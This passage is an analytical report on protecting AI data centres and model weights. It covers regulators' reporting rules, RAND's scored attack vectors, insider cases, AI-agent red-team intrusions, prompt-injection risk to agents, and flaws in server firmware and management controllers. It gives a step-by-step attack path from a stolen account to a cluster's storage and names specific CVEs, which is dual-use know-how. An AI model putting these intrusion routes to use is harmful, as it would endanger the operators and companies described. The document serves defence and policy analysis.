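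The same clause would probably have protected the reports from the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), under which anyone may request federal records. FOIA exempts information protected by another statute and, separately, confidential commercial information. Records requests are therefore the least worrying of the routes. The remaining risk is mostly human error. Readers can sometimes recover text from a badly redacted digital file, so BIS advised people commenting on the rule to scan a paper copy of their public version. The federal clause also doesn't cover what a company tells a county planning office or a utility, and state records laws vary.

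### Harmless items that add up

An attacker can also build a profile of a target from facts that seem harmless separately. A planning permit gives the address of a cluster, a press release names the tenant, a disclosure website shows how much backup fuel the site stores, and a leaked notice gives the quarter when training starts. By combining these facts, the attacker learns where to look, when the weights will be most valuable and how long the site could run without the grid.

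Published totals can also reveal individual figures. Suppose BIS announced that three clusters in one state drew a total of 500 megawatts. Anyone who had used satellite images to estimate two of them at 180 and 150 megawatts could subtract to estimate the third at 170. Statistical agencies usually withhold a total when only a few respondents contribute to it or when one respondent accounts for most of it. With so few companies above the thresholds, BIS could have published almost nothing by state.

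The EU's NIS 2 directive addresses a small part of this problem. Data-centre providers give their internet address ranges to national authorities, which leave those ranges out when they forward registrations to the EU's cybersecurity agency. An intruder in the central register would find names and contact details but not the machines' internet addresses. But the agency has to ask a national authority if it needs to match an attacked address to a company.

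### What the commenters asked for

BIS took comments on its proposal until 11 October 2024. The industry groups did not oppose reporting outright. CCIA, an association of computer and communications companies, used its *Comments to BIS on Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models* (2024) to ask BIS to publish its security protocols, replace email with something safer, collect as little as possible and state explicitly that FOIA would not apply. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) also wanted secure storage and a FOIA exemption. SIIA asked for an isolated environment with careful access controls and barriers to copying data out.

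Nine months after the intrusion into CISA's chemical tool, SIIA suggested that BIS might copy the portal through which software makers send security attestations to CISA. The two systems are different, but avoiding email does not by itself make a portal safe. Financial trade groups have since warned of significant risks in both encrypted email and portals run by regulators, in a July 2026 framework reproduced in Independent Banker's *Strengthening Sensitive Data Sharing Practices Between Supervised Institutions and Financial Regulators*.

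The groups also wanted fewer reports. CCIA and SIIA preferred one or two a year, and the Chamber wanted one. They argued that BIS had underestimated the work involved, which is believable, though their own members would have had to do that work. Fewer reports would mean fewer copies to steal, but a cluster at the reporting threshold can finish a reportable training run in about a month. With annual filing, a company could decide on a run, carry it out and release the model before its next report. CCIA's other idea seems better. If a cluster had not changed, the company would confirm that it was still operating, without sending the details again.

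MIRI (2024), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley that works on catastrophic risks from AI, agreed that the information was extremely sensitive. It argued that this should not become an excuse for insufficient reporting or oversight. BIS should instead sort what it received into three tiers:

- the highest, for algorithmic secrets, the locations of model weights and details of cybersecurity measures
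- a middle tier, for material such as test results that particular agencies could share but not publish
- the lowest, for general information that would do minimal harm if it got out

MIRI is right that secrecy alone is a poor reason not to collect information, since governments keep weapons designs. But tiers only help if the agency stores each one on a separate system and gives different people access to each. Labels on files in a single database would not slow down an intruder who controlled it.

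MIRI also wanted much more information than BIS did. It suggested asking for an inventory of each cluster's chips, data on customers who buy a lot of computing power, a list of people with access to the hardware, and the steps for shutting a cluster down, including the names of those authorised to order it. It also wanted details of employees who had recently left, especially those who had worked with sensitive information. These details could help officials spot a leak of know-how, but a foreign intelligence service could use them to find people to recruit. MIRI acknowledged that a leak from BIS would be a "large security liability" for the data centres.

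### The case for seeing more

The Future of Life Institute, another nonprofit, also wanted BIS to receive more information. Writing on its behalf in *Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements*, Chaudhry (2024) argued that developers' summaries can hide the most important results. A company that reports only the average result of its red-team tests might leave out the one test in which the model gave real help with a biological weapon. Chaudhry asked for the raw data, notice of any unforeseen dangerous ability within a week, and a confidential channel for employees who thought their company's report was misleading.

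Chaudhry also proposed a national registry of large groups of AI chips. Chip makers would report big sales and data centres would report what they had installed, so officials could compare the two. This would make clusters harder to hide. But it would also put a map of the country's AI computing in one place, and the cross-checking that makes the registry reliable requires several copies of the same facts.

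Another argument is that governments need the information to defend these sites. Belfield wrote in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024) that no AI company had yet reached SL3, the level RAND designed to stop criminal syndicates and insiders. Companies might need help from their intelligence services to reach the levels above it. An agency can't offer that help, or pass on a warning, if it doesn't know that a site exists or whom to call there. This is a strong case for collecting a contact and a rough assessment of the site's security, but a weaker one for keeping a full description of its defences in Washington.

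Governments might also want to verify an international agreement. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) considers how countries such as the United States and China could check that neither was secretly carrying out a banned training run. Each would first have to know where the other's chips were. Inspectors could count the chips and install cameras to check that they were not moved. Verifiers might instead confirm a chip's rough location remotely by measuring how quickly it responds to servers in known places, though an attacker who extracted the chip's secret key could fake the response. To check what the chips were being used for, a verifier could repeat part of the declared work in a data centre that both sides trusted.

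Scher and Thiergart think inspections could begin immediately but most other methods need years of development. Belfield describes one of these methods, proposed by another researcher, in which an auditor sends puzzles to random chips. A chip that fails to answer in time may be busy with an undeclared run, but the auditor learns nothing about the content of its work. If such methods succeed, a government could confirm a fact about a cluster without holding a file on it, as an inspector can already do by checking documents.

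### Reading documents without taking them

American bank groups have asked regulators to stop requiring firms to upload or email sensitive data, and to read it on site or on the firms' own computers instead, American Banker's *Bank groups warn of regulators' cybersecurity weaknesses* reported. SIFMA's *Joint Trades Regulator Data Security Letter* (2025), from a securities-industry association and other financial groups, warned that a breach at a regulator could expose the weaknesses of the firms it supervises.

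In July 2026, the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the OCC announced partial protections for the sensitive information they request from banks. Banks will tell examiners which requested documents they consider highly sensitive. WBK's *Federal Regulatory Developments*, a law firm's summary, lists network diagrams, detailed penetration test results and technical details of control weaknesses as examples. The agencies will then consider reading these documents on site or directly on the bank's systems, or accepting a redacted or summarised version, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Banking agencies promise new approach for handling sensitive information* (2026). The agencies also promised to tell a bank about a suspected leak within 72 hours.

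The promise is limited, because the agencies only have to "consider" these options, and the 72 hours start only once the affected agency has good reason to believe a leak occurred and has identified the affected banks. Still, the scheme covers the kind of documents that would be most dangerous in an AI report. BIS could have done something similar without a new law, because the Defense Production Act lets the government inspect a company's records and premises as well as demand reports.

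### One cluster, item by item

Suppose that a developer rents 120,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips in two linked buildings in Ohio. The cluster can perform 1.2 × 10^20 operations per second at 16-bit precision, so it is above the Commerce threshold, and it draws about 170 megawatts. The developer plans a training run of 5 × 10^26 operations starting in March. At 40 per cent of the cluster's maximum speed, that would take

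5 × 10^26 ÷ (0.4 × 1.2 × 10^20) ≈ 10^7 seconds, or about four months.

The table sets out one way to handle the information about it.

| Item | What the agency collects | Who may see it | What it publishes | Cost to the regulator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Location and ownership | Address, owner, tenant, two emergency contacts | Agency staff, grid and emergency officials | Number of clusters nationwide | Little, since most of this is public |
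| Computing power | A range, such as 1 to 2 × 10^20 operations per second | Agency staff | National total, once a year | Smaller expansions go unnoticed |
| Planned training run | Approximate size and starting quarter | A few named officials | Number of runs in the past year | Harder to time an inspection |
| Model weights | Name of the legal holder; the list of storage sites stays with the company | Named officials; inspectors read the list on site | Nothing | Cannot warn a storage site without asking the company first |
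| Physical and cyber defences | A grade and an inspection date; plans stay with the company | Inspectors on site; named officials see the grade | Nothing | Specialist inspectors, travel, no file to consult between visits |
| Red-team results | Summary with the range and worst results; raw data stays with the company | Government model testers | Nothing | Must trust the summary or send someone to check it |
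| Names of other staff | Nothing | Nobody | Nothing | Cannot contact individuals after a breach |
| Electricity use | Annual figure | Energy statisticians | Regional totals with enough sites in them | Cannot see changes in activity from month to month |

The defences are the expensive part. If four inspectors spent a week at each of 15 companies twice a year, the inspections would take 120 person-weeks, or roughly three full-time inspectors, before counting travel and preparation. Companies with many sites would take longer. It would also be hard to hire people who can judge the security of an AI cluster, because AI developers want to hire them too.

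A company might change its documents between visits. To detect this, the agency could keep a cryptographic hash of each document, a short code computed from the file that changes if anyone edits it. At the next visit, an inspector could recompute the hash and compare it with the stored one. The hashes would be of almost no use to a thief. The agency would need to protect them from alteration, and it couldn't use them to recover a document that the company had lost.

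Leaving documents with companies causes the most difficulty in an emergency. If an intelligence agency learned that attackers were exploiting a particular component, officials would have no files of their own to search and would have to ask every company whether its clusters used it. They could telephone 15 companies in a day, but not the 1,400 respondents that the Energy Information Administration expects for its electricity survey. At that scale, a central record of components might be worth the risk.

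The small number of companies also makes secure submission easier. S&P Global Market Intelligence reported that advisers consider paper and flash drives less efficient than electronic filing, which matters for the OCC because it oversees more than 1,000 banks. The Ohio developer would file four times a year. Even if all 15 companies did so, couriers would make only 60 deliveries of encrypted drives a year, and staff could read them on computers without internet access. The agency would have to pay for couriers and a secure room, check the drives for malicious software, and wait a day or two longer for each report.

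Collecting less information can also hurt the people the agency means to protect. CISA's chemical tool held personal details of 506,191 people whom plants had submitted for terrorism checks, but CISA had no authority to collect their addresses or telephone numbers. After the intrusion, it had to ask the plants to warn those people. The Ohio cluster's file should therefore contain two emergency contacts who could warn everyone else.

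Once the run ended, the agency could delete the plan for it and keep only a record that it took place. The agency could then no longer compare the developer's forecasts with actual results over several years, which might have revealed a habit of understating them. But a later intruder would find at most one current plan, whereas the intruder in CISA's tool may have been able to reach 16 years of files.

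## Break-ins through software, accounts and staff

Spies can learn about an AI developer's systems by breaking into them, without obtaining a government file that describes them. In its 2024 study, RAND listed 38 attack vectors, or specific ways of carrying out an attack, that could help someone steal model weights, and sorted them into nine categories.

| RAND's category | Vectors | What the attacker does |
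| --- | --- | --- |
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Uses a software flaw to run programs on the victim's machines |
| Compromising existing credentials | 4 | Takes over somebody's account, or widens what it may do |
| Undermining the access control system | 4 | Breaks the mechanism that checks passwords, keys and permissions |
| Bypassing the primary security system | 3 | Finds a copy, a setting or a login route that the main defences do not cover |
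| AI-specific vectors | 5 | Attacks machine-learning software, or copies a model by questioning it |
| Nontrivial access to data or networks | 3 | Listens in on cables and equipment, or reaches machines with no network connection |
| Unauthorised physical access | 7 | Gets to the hardware by stealth or by force |
| Supply chain attacks | 3 | Compromises a supplier whose products, code or staff the victim relies on |
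| Human intelligence | 5 | Recruits, pressures or plants people who have access |

RAND looked for a real attack that used each vector on its list. If it found no public example, it kept the vector if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several of them reported cases that had stayed secret. Outsiders can't check the few vectors included because of those secret cases.

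The list leaves out poisoned training data and other ways of damaging a model. For algorithmic insights, RAND's 2026 sequel identified 44 vectors.

### How likely each attacker is to succeed

RAND then estimated how likely each of its five attacker classes was to succeed with each vector. A score of 1 means a chance of up to 20 per cent, and each further point adds another 20 percentage points, so a 5 means more than 80 per cent. Three rows from RAND's table show how much the vectors differ:

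| Attack vector | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Social engineering (tricking people into giving access) | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Candidate placement (getting an agent hired) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Military takeover | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

By these scores, an amateur has about an even chance of tricking someone at an ordinary technology company into giving useful access, but only a state could realistically plant an employee. Nine of the 38 rows have a 1 for all three lower classes and a higher score for at least one of the upper two (RAND's text counts eight). A developer that only wanted to stop criminals could mostly ignore those nine. Defending against OC5 would mean addressing almost every row, since 20 have a 5, including all those for unauthorised code and human intelligence.

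The scores are less exact than they look because they are based on expert estimates. RAND collected the estimates, showed the experts the provisional results, and then held workshops to debate them. Most experts commented on only a minority of the vectors, and RAND encouraged them to focus on the scores they thought were wrong. It discarded opinions that known attacks contradicted and settled on what it calls a "center of mass" rather than an average. Of the 32 people it interviewed, 14 worked at AI companies and two specialized in insider threats.

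The scores also rest on two assumptions that pull in different directions. RAND's imaginary victim is an average technology company with only the commonest protections, and a leading AI developer is probably harder to break into. But an attack counts as a success if it directly helps the attacker towards the weights, even if several more steps remain. If a theft takes five steps and each has an 80 per cent chance, the whole has a chance of

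0.8^5 ≈ 0.33, or about one in three.

Repeated attempts work the other way. If three amateurs each have an even chance of tricking an employee, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.5^3 = 0.875.

Both calculations treat the attempts as independent, but they aren't entirely, because a company that trains its staff badly will tend to fail every time. This makes the first figure too low and the second too high.

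Some of the scores are probably also out of date. RAND marked seven vectors as ones that might change very quickly: social engineering, password cracking and the five AI-specific ones. It did not mark the rows on software flaws, yet Guo and Tomlinson report that the average time between the disclosure of a flaw and its first known use by attackers has fallen steeply since 2018. AI agents make attacks cheaper by replacing skilled labour. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) describes a case in which a suspected criminal used them to collect thousands of credentials in under six hours.

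### From an employee's account to the cluster

An outsider who wants a model's weights usually starts far from them, in staff email, chat, shared documents and laptops. An intruder who takes over one employee's account can read everything that employee can, which at an AI developer may well include research notes and code. The intruder can also pose as that employee, whom colleagues trust, to ask them for more.

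The best-tested fix for stolen passwords is a physical security key, a device that completes a login only on the genuine site. In 2018 Google told the journalist Brian Krebs that none of its more than 85,000 employees had lost a work account to phishing since it began requiring such keys in early 2017. A key helps much less once malicious software is running on an employee's laptop, because the employee has already logged in. To protect against such software, a company needs to manage and update its laptops itself, make login sessions expire quickly, and limit each account to what the person's job requires.

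Programmers also handle access keys, strings of characters that let one piece of software log in to another. No physical device protects these keys. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns* describes a group, UNC6780, that steals credentials for AI tools from programmers' environments and sells them to other criminals. Google also found a server used to manage more than 23,800 stolen secrets, including keys for cloud and AI services. Companies can limit the damage by issuing keys that expire within hours and keeping long-lived ones in a separate, closely watched store.

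The next layer is the login servers, which researchers use to reach the cluster. An intruder with a researcher's credentials can run commands and submit jobs as that researcher, and open the same datasets and checkpoints. In May 2020 intruders with stolen credentials got into several European supercomputers. ARCHER, Britain's national research supercomputer in Edinburgh, and centres in Germany and Switzerland cut off outside access while they investigated. The security team of EGI, a European federation of research computing centres, reported that the intruders were mining cryptocurrency, but someone looking for research data could have used the same accounts.

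Firewalls do little to stop an intruder who has valid credentials. Guo and Tomlinson recommend zero trust, a design built on the assumption that someone has already broken in, so the system keeps checking every user, device and program. A researcher would have separate credentials for the office and the cluster. The cluster credentials would work only from a company machine, and a login from an unexpected place would prompt a further check. These checks take time, and a system that manages thousands of chips has to make many of them.

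Users send their work from the login servers to the job scheduler, the software that decides which programs run on which machines. Ordinary users can only request chips through it, but an attacker who controls it can run programs on any machine in the cluster under any user's name, regardless of the permissions given to individual researchers.

Slurm is a common scheduler on AI clusters. In May 2022 SchedMD, the company that maintains it, disclosed a flaw (CVE-2022-29500) in how Slurm handled credentials. An ordinary user could have impersonated the scheduler's own account and used it to run programs with full administrative rights. Versions 21.08.8 and 20.11.9 fixed the flaw. Besides installing updates, operators can keep the scheduler on its own network and allow very few people to administer it.

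Many newer sites use Kubernetes, which does a similar job for cloud software. Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* describes North Korean attackers who used deception to cross a link between someone's personal and work devices, moved from there into a company's cloud, compromised its Kubernetes system and stole millions in cryptocurrency. Although these attackers wanted money, their case is the closest public match for the path described here, because they started with one person's device and ended up controlling the software that runs the machines.

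### The software that separates users

Clusters often run several users' jobs on the same machine. Operators separate the jobs by putting each one in a container or a virtual machine. A container holds a program and the files it needs but shares the core of the machine's operating system with other containers, while a virtual machine has its own operating system. A program that escapes from its container can take control of the whole machine, including every other job and any model loaded there.

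Containers cannot normally use a graphics chip, so Nvidia supplies the Container Toolkit to connect the two. Most clusters that combine containers with Nvidia's chips therefore have it. In September 2024 the security company Wiz disclosed a flaw in the toolkit, CVE-2024-0132, that gave a malicious container access to the host machine's files and could lead to full control of that machine. Wiz estimated that about a third of cloud environments had a vulnerable version. Nvidia's first fix, in version 1.16.2, was incomplete, and a second followed in version 1.17.4 in February 2025. In July 2025 Wiz disclosed another flaw that let containers escape to the host, CVE-2025-23266, which version 1.17.8 fixes.

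RAND's scores give a rough idea of how much installing such updates promptly helps. For flaws that already have a fix, the scores from OC1 to OC5 are 3, 4, 4, 5 and 5. For zero-days, flaws that the software's maker does not yet know about, they are 1, 2, 4, 5 and 5. So a company that always updates in time would greatly reduce the odds of success for amateurs and lone professionals, but hardly change them for crime syndicates and states. This comparison probably understates the benefit, because finding a zero-day costs money and using one risks revealing it. Even so, an AI developer has more reason than most to delay updates, because restarting machines interrupts a training run.

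How an attacker gets a hostile container onto the machine depends on who owns the cluster. On a developer's private cluster, the attacker first needs an account or a way to slip malicious code into someone else's job. On a shared cloud, the attacker may be able to rent space like any other customer. Guo and Tomlinson call the result a three-way "trust dilemma": customers want privacy, the model's owner wants to protect the weights, and the operator worries about hostile code from both. The simplest remedy is to give each customer whole machines, but this wastes capacity, and cloud companies earn more by filling every chip, sometimes with several customers at once.

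### Storage and administrators' accounts

Storage holds the checkpoints and the finished weights. By this stage an intruder may not need to exploit another flaw. The software that trains or serves a model already has permission to read its files, so an intruder who controls that software's account can copy them. If the account also has write permission, the intruder can alter or delete checkpoints.

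The standard measures are to narrow permissions, encrypt the files, keep the encryption keys on a different system and record every time someone reads a file. RAND also points out that most people who work with a model never need free access to the full weights. A researcher testing a model's answers, for instance, can send it questions through an interface that returns only the answers. Anyone who steals that researcher's account can then use the model but can't simply copy the weights.

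Extra copies undo much of this work. An engineer may put a checkpoint somewhere convenient for an experiment, with looser permissions than the original, and then forget about it. RAND gave this attack vector a 3 for crime syndicates and a 5 for both state classes, higher than its scores for breaking the access control system. Deleting old copies takes little effort once someone knows where they are.

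An intruder with an administrator's account can skip several of these layers. Companies can grant administrative rights for an hour at a time instead of permanently, and require a second person to approve the most dangerous actions. Guo and Tomlinson suggest human approval mainly to prevent the accidental release of the wrong model, but it would also force an intruder with one stolen account to steal a second or find a colleague who approves requests without checking them.

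### Staff as a way in

Insiders already have the access that outsiders must steal, so security keys and software updates do very little to stop them. RAND's experts disagreed about many attack vectors that involve people, but most came to regard insiders as a significant risk. A foreign intelligence service can recruit, coerce or plant an employee, and a careless employee may do much the same damage.

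Attackers recruit staff by appealing to money, ambition or loyalty. RAND gave bribery a 1 for the two lowest classes, a 4 for OC3 and OC4, and a 5 for OC5. Saudi Arabia recruited staff at Twitter, and in August 2022 a jury convicted Ahmad Abouammo, a former manager there, of acting as a Saudi agent. He had looked up private information about accounts that interested Saudi officials and had received a luxury watch and at least $300,000. This worked without a technical mistake by Twitter's engineers because staff could see more user data than their jobs required.

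The clearest case involving AI infrastructure is that of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Ding of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. According to the US Justice Department, Ding copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to a personal cloud account between May 2022 and April 2023. The documents described Google's AI chips, its network cards and the software that lets thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. They were algorithmic insights in a broad sense and included no model weights.

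Meanwhile, Ding was founding one Chinese start-up and discussing a job as chief technology officer at another. To prove economic espionage, prosecutors had to show that Ding knew or intended that the theft would benefit a foreign government, but not that an intelligence officer had asked for it. The verdict therefore doesn't establish that anyone recruited Ding.

The indictment dates the first uploads to May 2022, but Google did not notice a suspicious one until December 2023, some 19 months later. According to the indictment, a colleague also scanned Ding's badge at a Google building while Ding was in China. At the trial, Ding's lawyers argued that Google had not protected the documents well enough for them to count as trade secrets. The jury rejected this argument, but when thousands of employees can open a company's designs, it is hard to tell theft from ordinary reading.

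On 9 October 2026, police arrested an OpenAI engineer on suspicion of hiding a recording device in a conference room that executives used. The engineer has pleaded not guilty. TechSpot reported that OpenAI saw no sign of access to model weights. If the accusation is true, the aim was to overhear conversations, which the cluster's protections would not have prevented.

Instead of bribing an employee, an attacker may threaten to expose a secret or harm relatives. RAND gave extortion the same scores as bribery. No public case involves an AI developer's employee, but this is weak evidence either way because victims have strong reasons to keep quiet. Employers won't detect coercion by watching for unexplained wealth. A confidential way for staff to report pressure without losing their jobs would probably help more.

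People with family in an authoritarian country may be easier to threaten. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires citizens to assist the state's intelligence work. But a developer that rejected everyone with relatives in China would lose much of the field's talent, and that rule would not have excluded Abouammo, an American citizen.

Placement means getting one's own agent hired. RAND put its chance of success below 20 per cent for all attackers except states, and North Korea has since shown how well it can work for remote jobs. In June 2025 the Justice Department announced that North Korean workers had used false identities to get jobs at more than 100 American companies. Most seem to have wanted the wages, but in one case someone in the scheme opened files, including export-controlled technical data, at a Californian defence contractor that develops AI-powered equipment. Meeting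 new employees in person and checking their documents would stop most such schemes, but not a qualified engineer who applies under their own name. Only limits on what new employees can access would help in that case.

Carelessness has exposed more data than any proven spy. In 2023 Wiz found that AI researchers at Microsoft who meant to share some training data publicly had published a link to 38 terabytes of internal storage. The storage contained backups of two employees' computers, with passwords, access keys and more than 30,000 internal messages. Microsoft withdrew the link and said that no customer data had been exposed. Under RAND's classification this was an incorrect configuration, and an amateur who found the link could have used it.

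People outside the company can be careless too. RAND counts one leak of a leading model's weights and a possible second. The first was Meta's LLaMA, which leaked in 2023 after Meta sent it to approved researchers. The possible second was a model from the French developer Mistral, whose chief executive blamed an employee of an early customer.

Guo and Tomlinson also class AI agents as insiders, because agents act on their own with permissions a company has given them. An agent can damage systems by mistake, and an attacker may be able to redirect it by hiding instructions in a document it reads. RAND scores the closest attack vector, in which a prompt causes a system to run code, at 4 for every class of attacker from crime syndicates upwards. As with a new employee, it is sensible to give an agent its own identity and few permissions, and to keep a record of what it does.

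### Intrusions at AI developers

Early in 2023 an intruder entered OpenAI's internal messaging systems and took details about the design of its technology from a forum where staff discussed new work. The New York Times revealed the breach in July 2024 and reported that the intruder had not reached the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. OpenAI had told its staff and board in April 2023 but not the public or the FBI, so outsiders could not assess the breach for more than a year. OpenAI chose not to disclose it because the intruder had taken no information about customers or partners and because it believed the intruder was a private individual without ties to a foreign government.

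In October 2026 the security start-up Cathedral announced that it had entered Anthropic's business systems. Former members of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting body, founded the company. Cathedral was working under Anthropic's bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find and report flaws. *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) traces the entry to third-party software.

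*前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 凤凰网, gives a fuller account based on the Washington Post's reading of Cathedral's draft report. Cathedral's AI agents took less than 12 hours to find a way into Anthropic's internal systems through commercial software that several companies use for administration and sales. They reached meeting notes, details of salaries and job offers, and Slack conversations about advanced models.

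Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had entered limited parts of its sales, personnel and IT systems, which held some business contacts and basic user account records. According to Anthropic, Cathedral did not reach customers' exchanges with its models, or the code or weights of its AI systems. It also said Cathedral had first spent several days trying and failing to break into Anthropic's own software, which makes the 12 hours sound less alarming. Anthropic's monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral came forward, and the company cut off the access the same day.

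The two companies disagree mainly about what the intrusion means. Cathedral thinks weaknesses in everyday business software are enough to endanger the most advanced organisations. Anthropic accuses Cathedral of exaggerating the implications for national security, breaking the bounty's rules and failing to disclose everything it did. Alex Stamos, the chief information security officer of the AI company Cognition, reviewed the report for the Post and thought the researchers had found a serious problem. He also thought Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better, although that is hard to do.

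Anthropic has the stronger argument about the weights, because Cathedral got no further than the office layer. But conversations about advanced models are a likely place to find algorithmic insights. Cathedral had less than a day to read them, and an intelligence service that had read them for months might have learned a good deal without trying to break into a cluster.

Outsiders gained access to Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities, reportedly also through suppliers. eWeek's *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI* treats the episode as a failure to manage third-party risk. Being able to use a model does not give outsiders its weights, and Anthropic can withdraw their access once it notices. In the meantime, the group could use a model that Anthropic had withheld from the public.

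### Intrusions by states and criminals

Google attributes a longer campaign to UNC6508, a group it links to China. Between September 2023 and November 2025, the group stole data from American and Canadian universities, medical centres and military research institutions, according to iTnews' *Chinese-linked hackers targeted US, Canadian research facilities*. The subjects it looked for included artificial intelligence, defence intelligence, unmanned vehicles and medical research. Google did not name the victims, so outsiders cannot judge how valuable the stolen AI research was.

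China makes similar accusations against the United States. In October 2025 its Ministry of State Security said that the NSA had broken into the National Time Service Center, which keeps China's standard time. The ministry says the NSA began in 2022 by exploiting a flaw in staff members' mobile phones and later used stolen credentials to enter the centre's computers. This account has not been independently confirmed. The general claim that the United States conducts such operations is believable, since RAND cites leaked figures showing that American agencies carried out 231 offensive cyber operations in 2011. Chinese AI clusters need the same protection for staff phones and login servers as American ones.

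Some intruders have used their victims' computing power as well as their data. In September 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described how attackers' use of AI had developed since May. *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI in Breached Clouds* (Ticong, 2026) highlights its finding that UNC6508 had run an AI model inside clouds it had broken into. The model was open-weight, meaning its developer had published the weights for anyone to run. The victims paid for the computing, and because the requests did not go to an AI company, no such company could notice them and block the account.

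That intrusion went further than those at OpenAI and Anthropic in that the group controlled machines that could run models. But the machines were part of ordinary organisations' clouds, and nothing public suggests that the group entered a cluster where a leading developer trains its models. SiliconANGLE reports another case, in which an attacker found an exposed access key and used it to start GPU machines at the victim's expense. Limiting how many GPU machines an account may start, and sending an alert when it exceeds its usual number, would catch this fairly quickly.

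Criminals have also stolen finished models. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Google investigated several extortion cases from the second quarter of 2026 in which attackers took models, prompts, source code and research and threatened to publish them. The victims were technology, healthcare, pharmaceutical and media companies in North America and Europe. The attackers stole one healthcare company's own model. These models were presumably far smaller than those of the leading developers, and easier to steal.

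## Weaknesses in hardware, suppliers and protected memory

When engineers find an intruder on a server, they usually wipe its disks and reinstall the operating system. This does not remove code hidden in the firmware, the software stored on chips in the motherboard, network card and other parts, so an attacker who controls the firmware can keep access to the server. Firmware runs before the operating system loads, and security tools inside the operating system cannot reliably inspect it. The attacker may also be able to read memory or change what the operating system loads without setting off an alarm.

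### Management controllers

An attacker who takes over a server's management controller, a small computer used for remote administration, can switch the server off, view its console and replace its firmware. Thousands of servers in a GPU cloud may share a management network, and InfoQ's *BMC Vulnerabilities Put Thousands of Servers at Risk of Hardware-Level Compromise* (2026) warns that an attacker could use one compromised controller to reach other machines.

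Attackers have already hidden malicious software in these controllers. In 2021 the Iranian security company Amnpardaz described iLOBleed, which infected the firmware of HPE's controllers. It wiped servers' disks, and wiped them again if administrators reinstalled the operating system. *Lights Out*, a 2026 conference talk, lists iLOBleed in a timeline of controller attacks and research.

A customer who rents a server might leave malicious firmware on it for the next customer. *A Historic First*, by Eclypsium, a company that sells firmware security, describes the company's 2019 demonstration on IBM's cloud that malicious controller firmware could stay on a server after the customer had left. IBM then began reloading the factory firmware before giving a server to another customer.

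In March 2025 Eclypsium disclosed CVE-2024-54085, a flaw in MegaRAC, the controller firmware that the American company AMI supplies to many server makers. An attacker who could reach the controller over the network could gain administrator access without a password, then install malicious firmware or permanently damage the server. The affected machines included HPE's Cray XD670, which holds eight Nvidia H100 chips. NIST's entry for the flaw, *CVE-2024-54085*, also lists several NetApp products. AMI fixed the flaw in versions 12.7 and 13.5, but each server maker had to adapt the fix to its own models, and operators had to take machines out of service to install it.

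CISA (2025) added a management-controller flaw to its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities on 25 June 2025 and gave federal agencies until 16 July to deal with it. According to Eclypsium, it was the first flaw of this kind in the catalogue. The alert does not name the attackers or their victims, so outsiders cannot tell whether any of the victims was an AI company.

Some of Nvidia's newer AI systems have a second controller for the board that carries the GPUs. GCVE's *CVE-2025-23337* (2025) describes a flaw in GB200, GB300 and B300 systems that could let an administrator of the server's main controller take over the second one. Protecting the main controller therefore helps protect both. Nvidia's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* reports that the company's security researchers found 18 flaws in data-centre controller firmware and built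 nine working exploits.

The problem also affects equipment made outside the United States. In August 2026 the security company runZero disclosed more than a dozen further flaws in server management controllers. Its *Lights Out BMC Research* lists controllers from HPE, Dell, Supermicro, Japan's Fujitsu and China's H3C, and TechRadar's *Buggy microcontrollers making up some of the world's most important servers* adds Lenovo and Huawei. runZero's scans found 86,000 controllers exposed to the internet and 120,000 on internal networks. These figures cover servers of every kind, and a careful AI operator should have no controllers exposed to the internet. InfoQ recommends a separate management network, tightly restricted administrator access, no default passwords, current firmware and monitoring of management traffic. It also recommends making one team clearly responsible for the controllers,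 because infrastructure and security staff can each assume that the other is looking after them.

### A flaw in the code that starts servers

In October 2026, server makers had to deal with a flaw in EDK II, open-source code that most of them use in the firmware that starts a machine. Slashdot's *Code-Execution Flaw In UEFI Firmware Threatens Most Servers On Planet Earth* (2026), quoting Ars Technica, rates the flaw, CVE-2026-97631, 9.5 out of 10 for severity. It affects machines that start over a network, as servers often do when operators set up or reinstall them in bulk. An attacker on that network could crash the machine. If the attacker also knew its exact firmware, they might be able to run code before Secure Boot, which checks that only approved software loads. That code runs only once, but it could install something more lasting.

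AI models at Google and Anthropic found the flaw independently, in May and September, according to ThreatRoundup's *Google and Anthropic AI Both Found the 18-Year-Old UEFI Boot Bug* (2026). The discoverers had planned to disclose it in January 2027, but AMI posted a description with the corrected code in September 2026. By 2 December nobody had reported an attack, and most servers had not yet received new firmware. Until it arrives, operators can turn off network booting where they do not need it and isolate the network used for it where they do.

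### From the factory to the rack

Attackers can also alter hardware before it reaches a data centre. Eclypsium points out that one AI server can contain parts from dozens of suppliers, each with its own firmware. One such part is the management controller's chip, which probably comes from the Taiwanese company ASPEED. ASPEED has 70 per cent of the market, according to *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025). It designs the chip and a contract factory makes it. Another company solders the chip onto a server board and loads the firmware, a carrier delivers the server, and technicians install and later repair it.

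| Stage | What someone could alter | Closest public evidence | Main check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Design | Circuit plans, or blocks licensed from others | Crypto AG's weakened cipher machines | Independent review of the design |
| Chip fabrication | The circuit itself | Laboratory demonstrations | Comparing sample chips with the design |
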